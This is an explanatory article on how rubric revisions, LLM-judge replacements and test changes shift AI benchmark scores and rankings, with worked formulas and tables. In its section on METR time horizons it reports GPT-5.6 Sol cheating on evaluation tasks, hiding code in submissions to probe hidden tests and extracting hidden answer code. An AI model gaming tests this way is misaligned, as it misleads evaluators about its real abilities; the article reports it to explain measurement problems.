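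*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased the rubrics given to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Marks tended to shift more under methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than under the paper's own method, which converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusts the marks afterwards.

A judge can also fail to change its verdict when the meaning of a criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench and reversed a criterion for each while keeping the answer the same. A judge that followed the criterion would reverse its verdict every time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so for only 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another. When the criterion stayed the same and the answer was reversed instead, the judge changed its verdict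 in 37.7% of cases.

Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and answers, so some reversals may have been faulty. Stronger judges would probably do better. Even so, tightening a rubric may not make the marks stricter. Maintainers can test this by writing a few answers that should pass under the old rubric and fail under the new one, then checking whether the judge's marks change.

### The dispute over GPT-4

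By the summer of 2023, many users believed GPT-4 had become worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 using the same prompts and grading method. The June version was much worse at identifying prime numbers and at producing code that would run.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's capability differs from its behaviour, because a model that can do something may not do it in response to a particular prompt. Developers regularly adjust a model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is additional training after the main stage. Narayanan and Kapoor found evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but none that the model had lost capability.

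They criticized the mathematics test because every number in it was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Both versions were mostly guessing, and the test had rewarded the March version's guess. The coding test had checked only whether the output ran, not whether the program was correct. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running.

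A later version of Chen and colleagues' paper added composite numbers and a test of the code with the extra text removed. It also included a task on *happy numbers*, which eventually give 1 when you repeatedly add up the squares of their digits. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The table gives GPT-4's scores.

| Task | Condition | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
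| Prime or composite | prompt requests step-by-step reasoning | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite | prompt requests only the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | prompt requests step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | prompt requests only the answer | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | output tested as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code | extra text removed before testing | 52% | 70% |

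The June version mostly did not reason step by step when prompted to. Its average reply to the prime question was about 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March. When both versions were prompted for only an answer, accuracy on primes fell much less, and the June version did slightly better than the March version on happy numbers.

The large fall in the prime-number score remained even though half the numbers were now composite. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two groups chose their composite numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and all the remaining numbers prime would score about 84% on their test, the same as the March version of GPT-4. This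 doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its March replies and found mostly sound reasoning with some arithmetic errors.

The code results support Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly. With the extra text removed, the June version scored 18 points higher than the March version. That gain could be chance, since the test had only 50 problems, but there is no sign of a loss. The added text caused the 42-point fall in the original test.

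Each code comparison used one instrument for both versions of GPT-4, so each difference is a capability change in the narrow sense of S(m₂, t) − S(m₁, t). But one instrument measured the ability to return code that runs without editing, and the other measured the ability to write correct code. A fall in the score may therefore not be a loss of the ability the reader has in mind, even though a fixed instrument rules out an instrument effect.

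The formatting still mattered, because the prompt had asked for "the code only" and software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter, which counts as a failure only if the user's software distinguishes "[Yes]" from "[yes]".

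James Zou, a co-author of the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether GPT-4 was improving or declining.

### Exploited scoring in METR's time horizons

Exploits that benchmark authors did not foresee now affect evaluations of the most capable models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents software tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. The agent makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length L. In simplified form,

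P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L / h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At L = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task prohibits. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats such runs.

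| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs of the model. Other choices in the analysis matter much less. In March 2026, METR reported that capping task length at 8 hours reduced 50% time horizons by only 10% to 15%. Cheating has such a large effect partly because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and discarding the cheating runs left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

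Counting a run as a success when the model copied a hidden answer overstates the model's ability, because it has not shown it can do the work. Counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the exploit had been unavailable. Discarding the run biases the result if models cheat more often on tasks they find difficult. If METR caught all the cheating, the result of honest attempts should lie between the results from counting these runs as successes and as failures, apart from sampling noise.

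METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. The model's 270-hour figure is not comparable with the published figures for those two models, because those count cheating as failure.

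A written rule against cheating leaves some cases to judgment. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide which scores to change. Better detection or stricter reviewers would therefore lower a model's time horizon under the same rule. METR also believes the wording of its prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat.

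METR sometimes rewrites the tasks as well. For the version of its test suite released in January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. Most of these tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to exploit or had errors in their scoring code. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

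### Whether ability can be separated from the specification

These cases raise a more basic objection to separating a change in the model from a change in the test. An ability is an ability to do something, and the specification defines what that is, so a new specification defines a new ability. GPT-4's 52% for returning code that runs and its later 70% for writing correct code would then measure different abilities, like an athlete's results in the 100 metres and the long jump. No single quantity would have risen from 52 to 70, so the question of how much of the rise came from the model would be ill-posed.

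Criteria drift strengthens this objection. If people settle their criteria only after seeing outputs, the original specification was incomplete, and they may have to define success a little further with each new model. Even a benchmark whose text never changes could then measure a slightly different ability each year.

The two scores do measure different things, but comparing models does not require a quantity that stays the same across specifications. If the specification requires output that runs as returned, GPT-4's score changed by 10 − 52 = −42 points between March and June. If it requires only correct code, the score changed by 70 − 52 = +18 points. Both comparisons are well defined, and so is the effect of switching from the first specification to the second, which adds 0 points to the March score and 60 to the June score. A company that runs the output directly needs the first comparison,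 while a programmer who copies code by hand needs the second.

The objection also treats every revision as equally important. If maintainers correct one wrong answer in the key of a 200-item benchmark, the other 199 items stay the same, and the corrected item now tests what its author intended. It would be odd to say that the revised benchmark measures a new ability. Two specifications can agree to different degrees, and evaluators can measure how closely they agree by marking the same answers under both.

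A broader definition of capability does not by itself restore a single quantity, because evaluators must still choose which prompts to allow and what counts as success. Narayanan and Kapoor use such a definition, under which a model can have a capability that a particular prompt fails to bring out. They acknowledge the difficulty in their example of testing whether a number is prime. A model may list every possible factor and state that none divides the number, without showing any calculation, and they see no clear line between carrying out the test and pretending to.

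Relying on comparisons under fixed specifications means giving up the idea of a capability change that is independent of any specification, so anyone who claims that a model has improved needs to say which standard they used. When two reasonable standards give opposite results, as they did for GPT-4's code, it is correct to say that the model improved under one and got worse under the other.

The comparisons also require a definite mark for every answer under each specification. The invoice criterion does not specify how to mark the program that prints saved totals, so its author has to decide. That decision may be sensible, but it is new, and another author could have chosen differently. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol result from three possible decisions of this kind.

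Re-grading an old answer under a new rubric shows whether the model happened to meet the new criterion, but the model might have done better if it had been given that criterion. Testing this requires re-running the old model, which may no longer be available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI maintained dated versions of its models for only a few months.

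## Replacing the model that does the grading

Developers retire the models used as LLM judges just as they retire the models under test, and evaluators often choose to switch to a newer judge. The new judge may give different marks even if the questions, answers and rubric stay the same.

### How a judge's errors enter the score

A judge that marks answers right or wrong can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of correct answers it passes, and its *specificity*, c, is the share of wrong answers it fails. If a model gets a share p of the items right, the judge rightly passes sp of all items and passes another (1 − c)(1 − p) by mistake. The observed score is

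q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The table applies this to an invented model that gets 60% of the items right.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity (c) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Correct answers passed, as a share of all items | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| Wrong answers passed, as a share of all items | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Score (q) | 61.0% | 54.8% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 93.0% | 93.2% |

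The score falls by 6.2 points although the model's answers are the same. The old judge wrongly fails 3% of the answers and wrongly passes 4%, so its mistakes nearly cancel out. The new judge wrongly fails 6% and wrongly passes less than 1%, so its mistakes lower the score. An evaluator who compared only the judges' accuracy would expect no change, because the two are right almost equally often.

The formula can also be written as

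q = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p

The quantity s + c − 1, called *Youden's J*, is the fraction of a real difference between models that shows up in their scores. With the new judge, J is 0.88, so a model whose true accuracy is 10 points higher scores 8.8 points higher. If J is positive and the judge has the same error rates for every model, a better model has a higher expected score. A new judge can then shift and compress the scores, but it can change the ranking only by chance.

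*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an imperfect judge overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. The crossover is at a true accuracy of (1 − c) / [(1 − c) + (1 − s)], which is 67% for the old judge in the example and 17% for the new one.

### Correcting the score

Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

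p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the new judge, this gives (0.548 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.60, the right answer. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

In practice, people have to estimate s and c by marking some of the answers that the judge has marked. Suppose they label m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones, and the judge marks so many other answers that chance in q is negligible. From Lee and colleagues' formula, the standard error of the corrected score is then

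SE = √[ (1 − p)² c(1 − c) / m₀ + p² s(1 − s) / m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

With 100 labels of each kind, the standard error for the new judge is 2.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.2 points either way. Narrowing that to 1 point either way would take roughly 3,500 labels in total. Dividing by J makes the interval wider for poor judges, since halving J doubles the effect of any error in the estimates.

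*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs that GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not similar. People had labelled 164 pairs, 70 of them as similar. GPT-5.4 classified 61 of those 70 as similar and 91 of the other 94 as not similar, which gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. With only 70 similar pairs, the sensitivity is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The study's confidence intervals account for this, but the correction still depends on the error rates being the same across all 65,704 pairs.

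Sometimes it is better to use the human labels alone, without the judge. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to exceed about 85% on both before the corrected score can be more precise than the average of the same number of human labels. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous replies is better, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, which also compares replies, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

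### When error rates differ between models

The correction can make scores much less accurate if evaluators measure the error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. Suppose two models each get 60% right, and the new judge has a specificity of 0.98 for the first but 0.80 for the second, whose mistakes are more convincing. The second model scores 62.0%, and correcting that with the first model's error rates raises it to 68.2%. The models are equally good, but the correction widens the gap between their scores from 7.2 points to 8.2.

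*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to pass wrong answers that it would have given itself. It therefore overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models. The study recommends measuring error rates for each pair of model and judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a case where the correction made the estimate much worse. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead as estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

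| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between the models' judged scores already favored the wrong model, and the shared correction enlarged it by, in effect, dividing it by about 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed that bias, but dividing by a number as small as 0.09 made the interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, which starts from human marks on each model's own answers and uses the judge to refine the estimate, identified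 the better model but overstated its lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. Even if that difference could be chance, a shared correction can mislead when models score close together. On maths questions, the same two models were almost tied and their difference in J could have been chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 a statistically significant 8.9 points behind. A safe comparison therefore needs human labels for every model in it, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

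### Three ways a replacement judge can differ

Many judges score on a scale, and two error rates can't describe every way their scoring may change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied such judges to test the common assumption that newer ones are stricter. They compared adjacent versions of three open models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. They used fixed model files so that no provider could alter a judge during the study, and registered their main analyses before seeing the results.

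Both versions of each judge scored the same machine-learning research proposals under the same rubric. The proposals came from conference submissions whose soundness human reviewers had already rated. An anchor set of 48 contained 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 tested whether the anchor results held more widely.

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

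score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of each quality, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight each quality gets, b is an offset applied to every result, and g turns the result into a mark. A change in b raises or lowers every proposal's mark by about the same amount, so evaluators can adjust the old scores to match. A change in w can alter the order of the proposals, as in this invented example.

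| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | New score (weights 0.4 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The average falls only from 6.35 to 6.2, but the proposals swap ranks. An adjustment based only on the old scores can't reliably correct this, because two proposals with the same old score can get different new ones. Finally, if g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses *resolution* and gives almost everything the same mark.

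### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Each of the three replacements had a different main effect. The table gives average shifts and the separation between sound and flawed anchors in standard deviations. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation of sound and flawed | Kendall's τ on pool |
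|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 |

Qwen mainly became more lenient, by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool. It also separated sound from flawed proposals better than before.

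The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals differently from the old one. Its average shift across the pool could be due to chance, but it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It also agreed with the reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five judges. A replacement can therefore be a better judge and still produce scores that evaluators can't compare with the old ones.

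Mistral's scores stopped distinguishing between most proposals in version 3.2. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal. The average score alone would have suggested that Mistral had become more lenient. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it separated sound from flawed proposals better than its predecessor had. The problem was in converting an assessment into a number. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, and the same judge used a normal range of scores when it reviewed computer code.

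Some reordering would have happened without a new version, because these judges' scores also vary between runs. Zhang and Yang therefore had every judge score the pool twice. In all three families, the old and new versions agreed less with each other than either did with its own repeat run. Compared with a repeat run, replacing the judge changed the membership of the top 30% by an additional 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

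Another possible explanation is that the newer judge knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this with Qwen and Gemma by giving both versions of each model the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions hardly changed, and lists of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found. Lists of actual defects covered 29% and narrowed the gap for Qwen, but this result did not replicate with Mistral.

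### Why one adjustment did not restore the old scores

The obvious remedy is to score some anchors with both judges and fit a line that converts old scores into new ones:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

Zhang and Yang fitted this line on 24 anchors. They had decided in advance that it should remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It missed that target for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen it overshot, turning a gap of 0.18 standard deviations in one direction into 0.20 in the other. For Gemma it made the gap more than thirteen times as large. The old Gemma had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, so there was too little variation to fit a reliable slope, and the line was far off outside that range.

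With better anchors, chosen by drawing 80 proposals at random from the pool, the line typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap, but for Gemma it missed the two-thirds target in 77% of attempts. Even a line fitted on the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. That line could bring the averages together, but most proposals still had the wrong converted score.

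### GPT-5.5 and a test of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang used these results to design a test for evaluators to run before they adopt a new judge. Evaluators use about 200 calls on anchors from their own field to answer three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not use it |
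| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself | Re-grade everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

They then tried the test on two pairs of graders that had not been used to set the thresholds. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and separated sound from flawed proposals almost as well. DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper v4-flash. In both cases the test showed no loss of resolution and indicated an adjustment.

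The shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, when GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored the 220 pool proposals used for this check. The two versions disagreed on whether a proposal scored at least 6 in 33% of cases, compared with 12.5% on the anchors. Adjusting the old scores cut the disagreement to 19%.

The check also skipped the second question, since it applied only the thresholds for lost resolution and changed decisions. On the anchors, single runs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a Kendall's τ of 0.85 with each other, lower than the 0.89 between repeated runs of GPT-5.4 and the 0.92 between repeated runs of GPT-5.5. Under the test's rule, evaluators should have re-graded everything instead of adjusting the scores. Qwen would fail the same question. The rule may be too strict to be practical, since any detectable change in order triggers it.

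The anchors exaggerated Gemma's shift and understated GPT-5.5's, so they are better at detecting a problem than at measuring its size. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough for a working judge, as long as the set included both sound and flawed proposals. Mistral behaved differently on code, so evaluators need to repeat the test in each field. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and they have not tested the procedure on a switch from one model family to another.

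The five replacements show that a newer judge is not always stricter. On the same proposals with the same prompt, Qwen and DeepSeek became more lenient and GPT became stricter. Five replacements are far too few to establish which direction is more common.

### Whether newer judges are more accurate

Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrading the judge reliably makes its marks more accurate, which would make a change in marks easier to accept. They compared judges' verdicts with human labels on four datasets, following two upgrade paths: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

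Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Both gains were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next smallest. One was on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, where accuracy rose from 46% to 62%, and the other was on votes from Chatbot Arena. On the datasets that compare two answers, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next, and none of those changes was significant. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model was no better than the smallest.

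The best judge also depended on the dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90%, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM with 86%, and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena with 74%. A judge chosen for its result on one dataset could therefore be a worse choice for another.

Stronger judges were still biased, but less so. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 changed 32% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 15%. A majority vote over repeated runs of one judge barely helped, because the runs tended to make the same mistakes. With five votes, the smallest Qwen3's score on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

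These results don't show that upgrading MiniMax leaves benchmark scores unchanged. Two equally accurate judges can still give the same model scores 6 points apart, as in the invented example.

### A judge weaker than the models it grades

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems released with Omni-Judge, a small model trained to compare final answers with the answer key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) corrected faulty problems and released the result as Omni-MATH-2. They then took five models' answers to the 4,181 problems suitable for automatic grading and had both Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini mark them.

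| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro trails Kimi K2 Thinking by 3.6 points under Omni-Judge and leads it by 3.1 under GPT-5 mini. If each judge had the same error rates for both models, the ranking could reverse only by chance, so, barring chance, at least one judge's error rates differed between the models. Gemini's gain from the switch to GPT-5 mini also grew with difficulty, from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12.0 on the hardest.

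To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, excluding cases where the problem or key was faulty. It usually failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, it marked (3 + √93)/6 wrong because the key was 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

GPT-5's scores under the two judges differ by only about 44 answers, although the judges disagreed on 338. GPT-5 mini alone must have passed roughly 190 of those and Omni-Judge alone roughly 150, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals. Nearly equal totals are therefore poor evidence that two judges agree.

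The audit covered only GPT-5's answers, so it doesn't directly confirm Gemini's higher score. It also can't reveal mistakes that both judges made. Ballon and colleagues found some of these shared mistakes among problems they had excluded from the scores because a figure was missing. In 28 cases, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong.

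### Repeated runs of a pinned judge

Evaluators can avoid an unplanned replacement by *pinning* the judge to a fixed version, and they often set its temperature to zero as well. Its outputs can still vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much this variation affects a judge's verdicts. Four judges compared saved answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, and each judge repeated every comparison ten times. The prompts came from Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts).

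The table shows how often two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts on the same comparison.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

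Gemini's overall results were much steadier. No model moved into or out of its top one, three or five on either benchmark, and no model switched between beating and losing to the reference. Averaging explains this. If 4.9% of 500 verdicts differ between runs, and the changes are independent, a model's win rate typically varies by about 0.7 points, which matters only for models that are nearly tied. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and they swapped places in four of the ten runs.

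Other judges had less stable rankings. On Arena-Hard, the top three models in Sonnet 4.5's rankings differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and the top five in Sonnet 4.6's rankings differed in 53%. No judge changed its first-place model between runs.

Switching judges had a larger effect than rerunning the same judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 about 13, and the two Sonnet versions about 5. Agreement was higher on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, where the judges gave scores out of 10, the average ranged from 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 with Gemini, so a score there means little unless the report names the judge.

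Ayyagari also checked 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. That could be a preference for its own answers, but about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers had been cut off at a length limit, and the judges may have differed in how they treated incomplete answers.

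The exact rates may not carry over to other setups. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed. Ayyagari didn't disable caching, so some repeated requests may have returned a stored verdict. That would make a judge look more consistent than it is, and could partly explain Haiku's very low rate.

### What pinning secures

Pinning keeps a developer's update from replacing the judge halfway through a series of evaluations. This is worthwhile because replacing Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 reordered about one pair of models in nine. But when a company hosts the judge, pinning usually fixes only the reported version. The company can still change its hardware or software, a possibility Ayyagari could not rule out. Evaluators who need firmer control can run an open model from saved files, as Zhang and Yang did, and they should also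 fix the prompt, the reasoning budget and the code that reads the verdict. To detect any remaining changes, they can have the judge grade a fixed set of answers at intervals.

An unchanged judge can still distort comparisons over time, because its error rates depend on the answers it grades. Suppose an old model gets 70% of the items right, and a pinned judge accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.90) and rejects 98% of wrong ones (c = 0.98). The model scores 63.6%. A new model gets 80% right but writes its answers in forms the judge often fails to recognise, so s falls to 0.80 and the model scores 64.4%. The measured gain is 0.8 points when the real gain is 10, and checking the judge's version would not reveal the problem. This probably happened with Omni-Judge, which graded all five models with the same weights but still missed most of Gemini 3 Pro's lead.

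Pinning also works only while the version is available. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. Evaluators who saved the models' answers can have the new judge re-grade all of them, so that every score comes from the same judge. If they saved only the scores, they can't tell how much of the next change in scores comes from the new judge.

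## When a change of test reverses a ranking

Many readers use a benchmark only to find out which of two models is better. A revision that moves every score by ten points does not affect them if the order stays the same, but a half-point change matters if it puts a different model first.

### The condition for a reversal

Suppose model A leads model B by d points on the old instrument. When the instrument changes, A's score moves by g_A and B's by g_B. A's new lead is

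new lead = d + g_A − g_B

The order therefore reverses only if g_B − g_A is greater than d. If the difference equals d, the models tie. A change that moves every score by the same amount, however large, does not reverse the order, and neither does one that shrinks every gap in the same proportion. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Old score | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | +1 | 81 |
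| B | 78 | +4 | 82 |
| C | 70 | +2 | 72 |
| D | 60 | +9 | 69 |

The closer two scores are, the smaller the difference in gains needed to reverse their order. B trailed A by 2 points and gains 3 more than A, so it moves ahead. D gains 7 points more than C but stays behind because it trailed by 10.

A leaderboard of n models contains N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If R of them reverse, the *share of pairs reversed* is R/N, which is 1/6 or 17% in the example. Kendall's τ uses the same counts. If C pairs keep their order,

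τ = (C − R) / N

In the example, τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, τ equals 1 − 2R/N, so a τ of 0 means half the pairs reversed. When some models tie, a common variant, τ-b, replaces N with √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)), where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the old and new rankings.

Researchers often report how many models changed rank rather than how many pairs reversed, which makes the change look larger. Two of the four models above changed rank, but only one of the six pairs reversed. If the last of ten models moves to first place, all ten ranks change, but only 9 of the 45 pairs reverse.

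Some reversals are only sampling noise. Suppose A's true accuracy is 71% and B's is 69%, and evaluators test both models twice, each time on 200 new items. If the models' errors are independent, the better-scoring model will differ between the two tests 44% of the time, even with no change in the testing method. OpenAI changed five published results for its model GPT-6 Astra within hours of the launch, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. Re-grading saved answers with fixed code adds no such noise, but the new ranking can still put the worse model first, because the saved answers were partly luck.

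### More tests for the same code

HumanEval, once the standard coding benchmark, is a set of 164 short Python tasks. Its graders ran an average of 9.6 tests on each program. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote about 30 test inputs for each task, and a program made many more by altering them, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating a list item. A solution passed if its output matched that of a reference solution on every input. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the reference solutions, because 18 of the originals were faulty.

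The new tests caught mistakes that the old ones had missed. One task is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program passed all the original tests, even though it sorted the elements correctly and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep its order in Python.

Nearly every model's score fell, but by different amounts. The table gives four of the 26 models.

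| Model | Original tests | With added tests | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
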